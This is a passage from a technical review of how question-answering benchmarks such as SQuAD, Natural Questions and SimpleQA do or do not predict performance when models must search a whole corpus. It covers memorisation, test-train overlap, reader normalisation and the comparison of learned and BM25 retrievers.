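Larger models score higher on every set. With the extra training on names and dates, the largest model outscores ORQA on all three sets without retrieving anything. A high score on an end-to-end benchmark therefore doesn't show that a system searched well, or that it searched at all. Roberts and colleagues also point out drawbacks of relying on memory. The model cannot show where an answer came from, it generates realistic but made-up answers when its confidence is low, and there is no simple way to correct or delete a fact it has stored.

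### Repeated questions

Some of this apparent knowledge comes from the benchmarks' own training questions. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) took 1,000 test questions from each of the same three sets and compared them by hand with training questions that had similar answers. Between 27.5% and 33.6% had a near-duplicate in the training set. For instance, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is nearly identical to the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Between 58% and 72% of test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set.

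Lewis and colleagues then split the scores by type of overlap. These are the exact match results for Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (searches) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (searches) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues (searches) | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
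| T5, 11 billion (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

T5 is the best system on repeated questions, but on new ones it falls well behind every system that uses search. It trails Karpukhin and colleagues' system by less than 5 points on the full test set, but that system scores twice as high as T5 on questions with nothing repeated. BART, a smaller language model, does no better overall than a program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

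Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to occur in training, so the last column contains more questions with rare answers. These are probably harder for any system, which also explains part of the fall from left to right, but not why the gaps between systems change so much.

This study did not include SQuAD, which has some protection because its makers split the data by article. Its test questions concern articles absent from the training set, whereas the three sets above were split at random by question. Splitting by article does not protect against what a language model learns elsewhere.

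### How memory affects a reading score

*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART had trouble both remembering facts and using them to answer SQuAD's questions without the passage. By 2026, quite small models did better. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters answered 39.7% of the questions with no passage, and one with 135 million answered 11.2%. Versions trained on anonymised text answered only 1.9% and 0.4%, which suggests that the ordinary models were recalling facts about particular people and places.

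The effect on a reading score is easy to work out under a simple assumption. Suppose a model answers a share m of the questions from memory, whatever the passage contains, and reads the passage correctly for a share r of the others. Its score is then

S = m + (1 − m)r.

If a model answers a fraction m of the questions from memory and a fraction r of the rest by reading the passage, it scores m + (1 − m) × r. A model with m = 0.10 and r = 0.85 scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.865, and one with m = 0.50 and r = 0.75 scores 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.875. The second model scores higher although it is worse at reading. On documents about which neither model knew anything, the first would score 0.85 and the second 0.75.

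These numbers are invented, and in real models memory and reading interact. A passage can help a model retrieve a partly memorized fact, or make it answer wrongly when it would have been right without the passage. Measuring S and m therefore does not give r exactly, but reporting a closed-book score next to the reading score at least shows how large the problem could be.

*NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small language models with public training data, on questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions. Larger models answered more questions without a passage. All the models improved greatly when given a passage containing the answer, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models.

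*NanoKnow* also found that every version of the model did better on SQuAD with the original paragraph than with a passage from the training data that contained the same answer. The paper compares the training passage to a textbook and the original paragraph to an "answer booklet". One would expect this gap if workers fitted their questions to the paragraph. It also means that a score on SQuAD's own paragraphs overstates how well a model would read other text containing the same fact.

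Memory helps someone who only wants a correct answer, because it lets a system succeed when its search fails. It is a problem when a test is meant to predict how well a system will read a company's private files or yesterday's news, where memory is of little use.

### Tests of memory alone

Newer benchmarks test memory on purpose. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, because leading models had become too good at TriviaQA and Natural Questions for those sets to be useful for comparing them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, so that they were probably in a model's training data.

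Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded, as well as wrong answers and conflicting sources. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, corrected answers and kept 1,000 questions. Where they had a choice, they preferred questions that three leading models had all got wrong, so the scores understate how much models know about ordinary subjects. The table gives some of their results from September 2025, in percentages. F1 here combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model tried to answer.

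| Model | Tried to answer | Correct among those tried | Correct among all | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.9 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 53.8 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 54.1 | 19.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4 | 42.8 | 17.3 | 24.6 |

With tools such as search, models scored close to perfect. The questions are hard to answer from memory but easy to look up, as you would expect when SimpleQA's makers required at least two web pages to support each answer. The test is therefore a poor measure of which model is best at searching.

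The results also depend on how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1, but Claude answers about 16% of all questions incorrectly and Gemini 69%. In the research group Epoch AI's own runs of the test, reported on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told every model not to decline. This makes it easier to compare the models' factual knowledge, but the test no longer rewards a model for declining questions it would get wrong. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the test's data.

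### Declining when the text is not enough

A system that searches has to recognise when the text it found isn't enough to answer the question, and its memory can make that harder. Joren and colleagues, who sorted questions by whether the context was sufficient, also measured how often models declined to answer.

A text is sufficient, by one definition, if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even a false one. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Unlike the usual check for the answer's text, this test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance.

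Of the 115 hand-labelled cases, 63 had sufficient texts and 52 did not. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and in the remaining cases the model declined to answer.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 40.4 |
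| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 34.6 |

The top three models score within two questions of each other when the text is sufficient. When it is not, Gemini 1.5 Pro gives 21 wrong answers and GPT-4o gives 8. A test like the original SQuAD, whose passages always contain the answer, would not show this difference. The sample is small, and all the models date from 2024.

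Models were also less likely to decline to answer when given text. In one comparison, apparently on FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without text and 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because the text often contained the answer, but Joren and colleagues think that any text on the subject may also make a model too confident.

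The text supplied with a benchmark question does not always contain enough information to answer it. MuSiQue, whose questions each combine several facts, provides 20 short texts per question. Joren and colleagues sampled questions from the part of the dataset that is meant to be answerable, and their automatic rater classified the text as insufficient for 55.4% of them.

Researchers tried to teach Mistral 7B to decline to answer by replacing a fifth of the answers in its training data with "I don't know". This backfired on MuSiQue, where the original model declined 11.8% of the questions and got 59.4% wrong, while the retrained versions declined only 1–2% and got about 75% wrong. A separate small model worked better. It combined the main model's stated confidence with a judgment of whether the text was sufficient to answer the question, and blocked answers that seemed likely to be wrong.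 Among the answers that several models still gave, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* instead removes the model's memory by training it on anonymised text. When this model answered from a supplied text, its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the correct one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for a model with ordinary training.

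## The same models tested on a whole corpus

Researchers can check how well a model's score on supplied text predicts its performance on a whole corpus by pairing the model with a search engine and testing the whole system. Three experiments did this between 2017 and 2019, one with TrecQA and two with SQuAD.

### Word counting and a neural network on TrecQA

Sequiera and colleagues compared idf-weighted word overlap with a small convolutional neural network. On TrecQA's own candidates, the network scored a MAP of 0.740 and an MRR of 0.813, compared with 0.701 and 0.769 for word overlap. The network improved MAP by about 6%, though its inputs already included the baseline's counts. The best published system at the time had a MAP of 0.780, and no published result beat weighted word overlap until about 2013.

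The end-to-end test used the news collections that TrecQA's sentences came from. BM25 retrieved 200 documents for each of the 100 test questions, a program split them into sentences, and weighted word overlap ranked all the sentences. One condition kept this ranking, while in the other the network reordered the top k sentences.

TrecQA doesn't record which document a candidate came from, and its text differs slightly from the originals. Sequiera and colleagues therefore gave a retrieved sentence the label of the most similar TrecQA sentence if the two shared more than 70% of their distinct words. For instance, one TrecQA candidate reports Florence Nightingale's birth in 1820, and the original sentence is the same except that it begins with "On this date". They share 12 of 15 distinct words, or 80%, so the original gets the candidate's label.

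Most retrieved sentences had no such match. With ten sentences retrieved per question, 914 of the 1,000 from word overlap had no label, as did 916 of the 1,000 from the network. MAP and MRR count all of these as wrong.

| Sentences per question (k) | MAP, word overlap | MAP, network | MRR, word overlap | MRR, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.178 | 0.231 |
| 50 | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.188 | 0.223 |
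| 100 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.189 | 0.210 |
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.190 | 0.203 |
| 5,000 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.190 | 0.172 |

The network is ahead on both scores when it reorders a short list but behind on both when it reorders 5,000 sentences. It was trained on TrecQA's candidate lists, which are far shorter. In the longer lists, it may have ranked misleading sentences too high or moved up correct ones that nobody had labelled, and these figures do not show which.

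Another score, rank-biased precision, comes with a measure of uncertainty, which is how much the score would rise if every unlabelled sentence were correct. At the setting used, it gives first place half of the total weight, second place a quarter and so on. With ten sentences per question, word overlap scored 0.09 but could be as high as 0.96, and the network scored 0.12 but could be as high as 0.95.

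Sequiera and colleagues also used b-pref, which ignores unlabelled sentences and measures how often a correct sentence ranks above an incorrect one. The network did better than word overlap when both ranked every sentence from the retrieved documents. On the top five sentences, which are closer to what a user would see, the network scored 0.1593 and word overlap scored 0.1590.

### What two assessors preferred

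Since the labels could not settle the matter, two of the researchers compared the top five answers from each method side by side. They did not know which method had produced which list, and each list was placed on the left or right at random.

| Judgment | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Network better | 30 | 39 |
| Word overlap better | 17 | 18 |
| Both equally good | 14 | 11 |
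| Both equally bad | 39 | 32 |

Both assessors preferred the network, and Sequiera and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for the second assessor. For the first, a result at least as lopsided as 30 to 17 in the network's favour would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and one that lopsided in either direction about 8% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41. Given how often each assessor chose each judgment, this means they agreed on about 58 of the 100 questions. They favoured the same method overall, but often on different questions.

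The two lists may have differed only in order. According to the paper, the network only reorders the k sentences that word overlap ranks highest, so with k set to five, both lists would contain the same sentences. That would also explain why the b-pref scores are almost identical. If so, the assessors were responding to order alone, and the network could not move up a good sentence from below the top five.

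The two methods therefore ranked in the same order in the end-to-end test as on TrecQA, but only human assessors could detect this order. For about a third of the questions, neither method gave the assessors a useful answer.

### DrQA, from one paragraph to all of Wikipedia

End-to-end tests are easier to score with SQuAD, because a program can compare a short answer with the reference answer wherever the system found it. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) tested a system called DrQA this way. DrQA's retriever compares the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a question with those in about 5 million Wikipedia articles, and returns five articles. Its reader, trained on SQuAD's paragraphs, scores the spans in every paragraph of those articles, and the system returns the highest-scoring span.

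DrQA's reader scored 69.5% exact match on SQuAD's 10,570 development questions when given the gold paragraph, and 49.4% when given the whole article. DrQA scored 27.1% when it had to search all of Wikipedia.

DrQA's retriever did fairly well. At least one of the five articles it returned contained the answer's text for 77.8% of the questions, compared with 62.7% for Wikipedia's own search engine. If the reader had kept its accuracy of 69.5% on these questions and failed on the rest, DrQA would have scored 0.778 × 69.5, or about 54%, which is twice its actual score.

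If a reader had done as well on the retrieved articles as on the whole correct article, where the score was 49.4%, it would have scored about 38% (0.778 × 49.4).

| | Exact match | Points lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Gold paragraph | 69.5 | – |
| After allowing for missed articles | 54.1 | 15.4 |
| After allowing for the rest of the article | 38.4 | 15.7 |
| Actual score on all of Wikipedia | 27.1 | 11.3 |

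Missed articles account for a little over a third of the fall, and even that may overstate the role of retrieval. If the retriever had found the answer to every question and the reader had stayed as accurate as it was on the retrieved articles, the score would have risen only from 27.1% to 34.8%.

The comparison is not exact, because Chen and colleagues used a simplified reader for the full Wikipedia test, without features such as each word's part of speech. Removing most of these features lowered F1 by only 0.8 points on gold paragraphs, so the simplification can explain little of the loss.

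### Where the rest of the loss came from

Much of the drop in accuracy came from distractors. A SQuAD paragraph has about 155 words, according to Min and colleagues. *Retrieve, Read, Rerank* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2019), which uses a slightly different count, reports an average of about 5,300 words for the full article and about 38,000 for the top five articles together. The reader model had to reject roughly 250 times as much text as in the standard test. Chen and colleagues attribute many of its errors on full articles to sentences closely related to the subject of the question.

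Questions that lose their meaning without the paragraph also lower the score. Clark and Gardner (2018), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, labelled 500 random SQuAD questions by how much context a reader needs to understand them:

- 67.4% make sense on their own.
- 22.6% make sense to someone who knows the article's title, such as "What individual is the school named after?" for the article on Harvard University.
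- 10% need the paragraph, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?"

About a third of the questions are therefore unclear when a system receives them alone. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute much of DrQA's fall to the way workers wrote SQuAD's questions.

DrQA also did badly on questions without this problem. On 694 TREC evaluation questions, which people wrote to stand alone, its retriever found an article containing the answer 86.0% of the time. The SQuAD-trained reader answered only 19.7% correctly, and a version with extra training on TREC questions answered 25.7%. No gold-paragraph score exists for these questions, so the size of the drop is unknown, but missing context cannot explain the low scores.

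Finally, the recall of 77.8% is probably too high, because an article can contain the answer's text without supporting the answer. Clark and Gardner examined 200 questions that their system got wrong on a version of TriviaQA in which every question comes with a web document containing the answer's text. For 40.5% of these questions, the document didn't have enough evidence to answer them. The share among all questions would be lower, since a system is more likely to fail when the evidence is missing.

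Chen and colleagues' three scores don't separate the effect of each cause. The step from paragraph to article combines distractors with some loss of context, and the final step combines both with unsupported answers.

A better reader could recover some of the loss. *Weaver* (Raison, Mazaré and colleagues, 2018) replaced DrQA's reader with one that processes the question and the text together from the start. The paper reports that the new reader was about 5% better on single paragraphs and more than 15% better on all of Wikipedia. In this case, the reader that scored higher on SQuAD was also better on the whole corpus, but the SQuAD scores understated the improvement.

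### Articles, paragraphs and sentences

For BERTserini, Yang and colleagues used the same copy of Wikipedia and the same questions as DrQA, with BERT as the reader and BM25 as the retriever. BM25 searched either 5.08 million articles, 29.5 million paragraphs or 79.5 million sentences, and they varied the number retrieved so that the reader always received about the same amount of text.

| Unit retrieved | Number retrieved | Recall | Exact match | Exact match divided by recall |
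|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 5 | 63.1 | 19.1 | 0.30 |
| Sentence | 78 | 67.5 | 34.0 | 0.50 |
| Paragraph | 29 | 75.0 | 36.6 | 0.49 |
| Paragraph | 100 | 85.8 | 38.6 | 0.45 |

Given the same amount of text, the same reader scores almost twice as high on paragraphs as on articles. Higher recall explains only part of this gain. Yang and colleagues believe that the many irrelevant sentences in an article distract the reader. BM25 removes much of that material when it selects paragraphs separately.

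Sentences seem to do worse than paragraphs because their recall is lower. The last column shows that when the answer was present, the reader did about equally well on both. A sentence has fewer words for BM25 to match, and it may refer to its subject only as "it" or "the company". The paper suggests instead that a single sentence often lacks the context a reader needs.

BERT reads SQuAD's own paragraphs much better than DrQA's reader does. Hu and colleagues give an F1 of 90.9 for BERT's larger version and 78.8 for DrQA's reader, and the smaller version used in BERTserini also beats DrQA's. But with five retrieved articles, BERTserini's exact match was 19.1% and DrQA's was 27.1%. BERTserini had lower recall in this setting, and its reader was also less accurate when the answer was present (0.30 against 0.35). The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to reading alone, but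 the readers' SQuAD scores would have suggested the opposite order.

How the text is divided into passages also matters. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-passage BERT*, split Wikipedia into passages of 50, 100 and 200 words and found that exact match scores varied only from 34.8% to 35.7%. Overlapping the 100-word passages by half raised the score from 35.7% to 40.4%. Without overlap, a cut can separate an answer from the words that show it is the answer. This problem doesn't arise in SQuAD, because each answer comes with a complete paragraph.

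### Three curves

Yang and colleagues then varied the number of retrieved paragraphs up to 100 and plotted recall with two versions of exact match. Top exact match is the system's ordinary score. Top-k exact match counts a question as correct if the reader marked a correct answer in any retrieved paragraph, even if it scored a wrong answer higher.

The distance from the recall curve to 100% is the share of questions for which retrieval failed. The gap between recall and top-k exact match is the share for which the retrieved paragraphs contained the answer but the reader marked something else in every paragraph. The gap between the two exact match curves is the share for which the reader marked a correct answer in one paragraph but ranked a wrong answer from another higher.

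With 100 paragraphs, these two gaps add up to the 47 points that perfect reading could have added, so Yang and colleagues did not consider retrieval the main bottleneck. The ordinary score hardly rose after about ten paragraphs, although recall kept growing. The larger gap seemed to be between the two exact match curves, where the reader had found the answer but the system chose another.

BERTserini's search, a standard formula with default settings, usually returned a paragraph containing the answer. The system lost more points choosing among its own answers from different paragraphs than it lost to failed searches. These results weaken the argument that the main problem with benchmarks that supply the text is that they hide retrieval failures. SQuAD also omits the choice among answers, since its reader gets only one paragraph.

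However, the size of the gap between the two exact match curves is uncertain. A reader that marks 100 spans may match the answer's text by chance, particularly if the answer is a small number or a common name. Top-k exact match would count this as a success. Yang and colleagues also note that some "wrong" answers may be acceptable, for instance when the right answer has changed over time.

### Why scores from different passages do not compare

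Clark and Gardner explain why a reader with a good SQuAD score can be bad at this choice. A reader gives each span a raw score, then converts the raw scores in the paragraph into probabilities with a function called softmax. The probability of a span with raw score s is

e^s / (sum of e^t over the raw scores t of all spans in the paragraph).

Adding the same number to every raw score in a paragraph leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Training on single paragraphs penalises the reader only for giving the correct span a low probability, so the raw scores of different paragraphs can end up on different scales.

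Suppose paragraph A contains the answer, which has a raw score of 5, and one wrong span, which has a score of 2. The answer's probability within A is 95%, close to the ideal of 100%. Paragraph B is irrelevant, but its two spans score 8 and 7.5. A system that compares raw scores returns the span with a score of 8 from paragraph B, even though the reader scored the answer above the wrong span in paragraph A.

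Comparing the probabilities would not solve the problem. They add up to 100% in every paragraph, so the only plausible name in an irrelevant paragraph may get a probability close to 100%.

Clark and Gardner suggest that a second cause is training only on paragraphs that contain an answer, which lets a model do well by looking for a phrase of the right type, such as a date or a person. For the question "Who was Warsz?", their model found "nobleman" in the correct paragraph but assigned higher confidence to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a sentence about famous people born in Warsaw. For a question about the number of tree species in the rainforest, it ranked 1,160,000, an area in square miles, above the correct answer of 1,100.

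Their remedy, shared normalisation, trains the reader on several paragraphs per question, including some without an answer, and makes the probabilities add up to 100% across all of them. In the example above, the correct span would have a probability of only 3%, because the sum would include the high scores from paragraph B. Training would lower the scores in B and raise the correct score in A. The reader still processes each paragraph separately, so it needs no new way of combining text.

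To test this without a search engine, Clark and Gardner gave the reader paragraphs from the correct Wikipedia article. With ordinary training, its score began to fall once it received more than two paragraphs, but with shared normalisation it kept improving and reached an exact-match score of 64.1% with 15 paragraphs.

The gain from shared normalisation does not appear in the standard SQuAD test. Clark and Gardner (2017), in an earlier version of the same paper, report an exact match on gold paragraphs of 71.6% with ordinary training and 71.2% with shared normalisation. Choosing between the two on this score would favour ordinary training, which fails on longer documents.

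### Training on what the retriever returns

BERTserini compared raw scores from BERT, and its reader was trained only on SQuAD's paragraphs, so both of Clark and Gardner's explanations apply to it. A follow-up paper, *Data Augmentation for BERT Fine-Tuning in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2019), kept the same retriever and changed only the reader's training. They used BM25 to retrieve ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each training question and sorted them by whether they contained the answer's text. Recall was 85.9% in every row of the table.

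| Training text for the reader | Exact match |
|---|---|
| SQuAD's paragraphs | 41.8 |
| Retrieved paragraphs with the answer | 44.0 |
| Retrieved paragraphs with and without the answer | 48.7 |
| Retrieved paragraphs of both kinds, then SQuAD's | 47.4 |
| SQuAD's paragraphs, then retrieved ones of both kinds | 50.2 |

The first row is higher than BERTserini's earlier 38.6% because the software had improved, mainly through a newer version of the search engine. Since the reader always received the same paragraphs at test time, the remaining gain of 8.4 points came entirely from better reading and better choices between paragraphs. This supports the conclusion about the bottleneck more strongly than the three curves do, because it shows that a large gain was possible without changing retrieval.

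More than half of that gain came from adding paragraphs without the answer, which SQuAD's original training set lacks. The last two rows use the same data in a different order, and the reader scored almost 3 points lower when it was trained on SQuAD's paragraphs last. It seems to have adapted to whichever data came last, and gold paragraphs prepared it less well for a real search.

The same approach worked on TriviaQA, where exact match rose from 51.0% to 54.4%, and on two Chinese datasets, where the best versions gained about 5 points. On TriviaQA, training with only the retrieved paragraphs that contained the answer made the reader worse. Some of these paragraphs probably contain the answer's text by coincidence, and so train the reader to select it where it doesn't answer the question.

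Wang and colleagues tested whether normalisation matters even when the reader has been trained on passages without answers. They trained two versions of BERT on the same retrieved passages, with probabilities adding up to 100% either within each passage or across all of them. Without scores from a separate passage ranker, the first version got much worse as the number of passages grew, while the second improved up to about ten passages and then levelled off. With the ranker's scores, exact match on SQuAD questions was 45.4% for the first version and 51.2% for the second. Using a model about three times the size raised the second version's score only to 53.0%, a smaller gain than the one from normalising across passages.

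### How many passages to read

The best number of passages also depends on the corpus. In *Adaptive Document Retrieval for Deep Question Answering*, Kratzwald and Feuerriegel (2018) ran DrQA on the 694 TREC questions with corpora of different sizes. The smallest corpus held one article per question that contained the answer, plus a modest number of others, and the largest was all of Wikipedia.

A system that read only the top article did best on the smallest corpus but came last on the full corpus, where a system that read ten articles did best. As the corpus grows, the top article is less likely to be the right one, but a longer list often contains the answer several times, which gives the reading model more chances to find it. Kratzwald and Feuerriegel acknowledge that their design favours the single article on small corpora, since each question started with exactly one correct article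 and there were few other articles that the retriever could mistake for it.

They also trained DrQA to choose the number of articles for each question, based on how the retriever's scores were spread over the list. Their best versions gained only 0.5 to 2 points on four sets of questions, but the best settings differed between corpora. A test with a short list of supplied texts resembles the smallest corpus, so it could lead a researcher to choose settings that do badly on a large one.

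### Which stage limits the score

Retrieval became a larger part of the problem as reading models improved. Hu and colleagues built RE³QA, a system in which one BERT model selects passages, reads them and reorders the candidate answers. Given the correct article, it had an exact-match score of 80.7%, compared with 49.4% for DrQA. When it had to search all of Wikipedia, it scored 41.9%.

RE³QA started from five articles, as DrQA did, and kept the most promising paragraphs. These contained the answer for 99.0% of questions when the system had the correct article and for 64.9% when it had to search. If reading accuracy had stayed the same, this fall in recall alone would have lowered the score to about 53%. It explains 28 of the 39 points lost, or more than two thirds, whereas missed articles explained little more than a third of DrQA's fall. Recall accounted for more of RE³QA's loss because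 its reader had largely learned to ignore irrelevant text in an article.

BERTserini's result depends on its high recall with 100 paragraphs, which RE³QA didn't have, and on what counts as successful retrieval. *Revisiting the Open-Domain Question Answering Pipeline* (Semnani and Pandey, 2020) describes Mindstone, which retrieves 100 paragraphs with BM25, reorders them with a BERT-based ranker and reads the best ones. Semnani and Pandey counted a retrieved paragraph as a success only if it was the one the SQuAD worker had seen. By this standard, Mindstone's recall for the top N paragraphs was almost the same as the share of questions with a correct answer among its top N answers. They conclude that the reader was not the bottleneck and that further work should go into the retriever or the ranker.

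Their standard is too strict, because another paragraph may give the same fact. BERTserini accepts any paragraph that contains the answer's text, which is too lenient. The true share of retrieval failures lies between the two estimates. The two curves could also have the same totals for different sets of questions.

The papers disagree less about what to improve than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues found that BERTserini was weak at choosing between paragraphs that BM25 had already retrieved, and Mindstone's ranker addresses this weakness. Answer selection benchmarks test the same task. With a ranker trained first on MS MARCO alone and the smaller of two readers, Mindstone had an exact match of 44.3%. Further training of the ranker on SQuAD questions, including paragraphs from Mindstone's own search, raised this to 53.9%, and the larger reader added another 4.2 points. Supplied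 candidates were useful for training the ranker, but further training on text closer to what it would have to rank added almost 10 points.

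## Experiments that change only the retriever

Yang and colleagues, like Semnani and Pandey, relied on the recall of a single search component to find the weak stage of their system. A more direct test swaps the retriever, keeps the questions, corpus and reader the same, and compares the final answers. The swap can change both R and a in the formula R·a + (1 − R)·b, and the final score includes both effects.

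Researchers keep the reader the same in one of two ways. Some reuse a single trained reader, which may have adapted to the retriever that supplied its training passages. Others keep only the reader's design and train a new copy on each retriever's passages.

### How a learned retriever scores a passage

In ORQA, the system that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2019, one copy of BERT turns the question into a vector of 128 numbers, and a second copy does the same for each block of Wikipedia text. The score of a block is the inner product of the two vectors:

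S_retr(b, q) = h_q · h_b.

A program computes the score by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the question and block vectors and adding the results. If the vectors had only two numbers, a question at (2, 1) and a block at (1.5, 0.5) would have a score of 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. The same question and a block at (0.5, 1) would have a score of 2.

BM25 fits the same form if each text has a vector with one position for every word in the vocabulary, nearly all of them zero. A learned vector is much shorter, so it cannot record exactly which words a text contains.

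A block's vector does not depend on the question, so a program can compute the vectors of all 13 million blocks in advance. A network that reads the question and the block together can judge the match better, but it would have to process every block again for each new question. DPR, the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, searched 21 million passages for 995 questions per second, while BM25 processed 23.7 questions per second on each processor thread. Computing the passage vectors for DPR took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the index took another 8.5 hours. Preparing the passages for BM25 took about half an hour.

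Vectors from an ordinary language model work badly for retrieval. When Lee and colleagues started from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018, their system answered 4.7% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 26.5% for BM25. They therefore pretrained ORQA's retriever on the inverse cloze task, in which the retriever receives a sentence removed from a block of text and has to pick that block from among thousands of others. In their example, the sentence says that "they" are slower than horses but have great stamina, and the right block is about zebras.

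In one case out of ten, the program left the sentence in its block so that the retriever would also learn to match words. The score on Natural Questions fell by almost 10 points when the program always removed the sentence. It fell by 6 points when the program never removed it, which gave nearly the same results as BM25. Lee and colleagues then trained the question side of the retriever together with the reader, using only questions and their answers.

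### ORQA against BM25

For the comparison, they combined the same reader design with either retriever. The table gives exact match on the test questions of five sets.

| Questions | Did the writer know the answer? | BM25 | ORQA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | No | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions (Google's suggested searches) | No | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
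| CuratedTrec (TREC questions, from search logs) | No | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | Yes, and saw the passage | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

The 47.1 that Roberts and colleagues list for ORQA on TriviaQA, in their comparison with T5, is the score of the BM25 version.

Which retriever is better depends on the questions. ORQA did worse than BM25 on SQuAD but better on WebQuestions, so a researcher who tested on only one of these datasets would have misjudged how the two retrievers compare in general.

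The two systems also failed on different questions. For "how many senators per state in the us", ORQA found a passage saying that two senators represent each state, while BM25 retrieved a passage about the Georgia Constitution, from which the reader took the answer 56. For a question about the publication date of the children's book *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down*, BM25 found the right book and ORQA found an earlier one in the series. Lee and colleagues say ORQA makes such errors because its 128 numbers cannot represent very specific names precisely.

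### Who wrote the question

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern in the table to what the question writers knew. People who type a question into a search engine want to learn the answer and may not know the words that a good passage uses. Writers who already know the answer tend to include hints. One TriviaQA question, which asks what a writer called his home in Hollywood, gives his name and also describes him as the "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz". Such hints give BM25 more words to match. SQuAD's writers also had the passage in front of them, which further increases the overlap between the words in the question and the passage.

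*ReQA* (Ahmad, Constant and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap. On average, 31.7% of the words in a SQuAD question also occur in the sentence that answers it, compared with 24.3% for Natural Questions. At the average question lengths, the difference is about one shared word per question.

ORQA's poor result on SQuAD probably comes mostly from training on too few articles, rather than from overlap. All of SQuAD's questions come from just 536 articles, and a retriever can learn to favour the ones it was trained on. For development, Lee and colleagues held out a random tenth of the training questions, which concern the same articles as the rest. ORQA trailed BM25 by only 1.6 points on these, but by 13 on the test questions, which concern other articles. The question writers worked in the same way for both sets, so overlap probably doesn't explain the larger gap.

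Lee and colleagues give the same reason for advising researchers to stop training and testing end-to-end systems on SQuAD. Their advice applies more strongly to learned retrievers than to a system like BERTserini, whose BM25 search is not trained on the questions.

Questions from real searches are also biased. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the answers to these questions usually come from a search engine's results, as in MS MARCO. SQuAD's answers can be in articles on a different subject, which a search for the question's words might miss. Ahmad and colleagues therefore recommend testing on both kinds of question.

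### DPR and the strength of its baseline

Karpukhin and colleagues dropped the inverse cloze task and trained DPR directly on questions paired with passages that answer them. For each question, the retriever had to score the right passage above the passages for the other questions in the same batch and above misleading passages that BM25 had found. Adding one BM25 passage per question raised recall at 5 on Natural Questions from 55.8% to 65.8%.

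They then gave passages from each retriever to a reader of the same design. The table gives exact-match scores, with a separate DPR model for each set of questions.

| Questions | BM25 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| WebQuestions | 29.9 | 34.6 |
| CuratedTrec | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| SQuAD | 38.1 | 29.8 |

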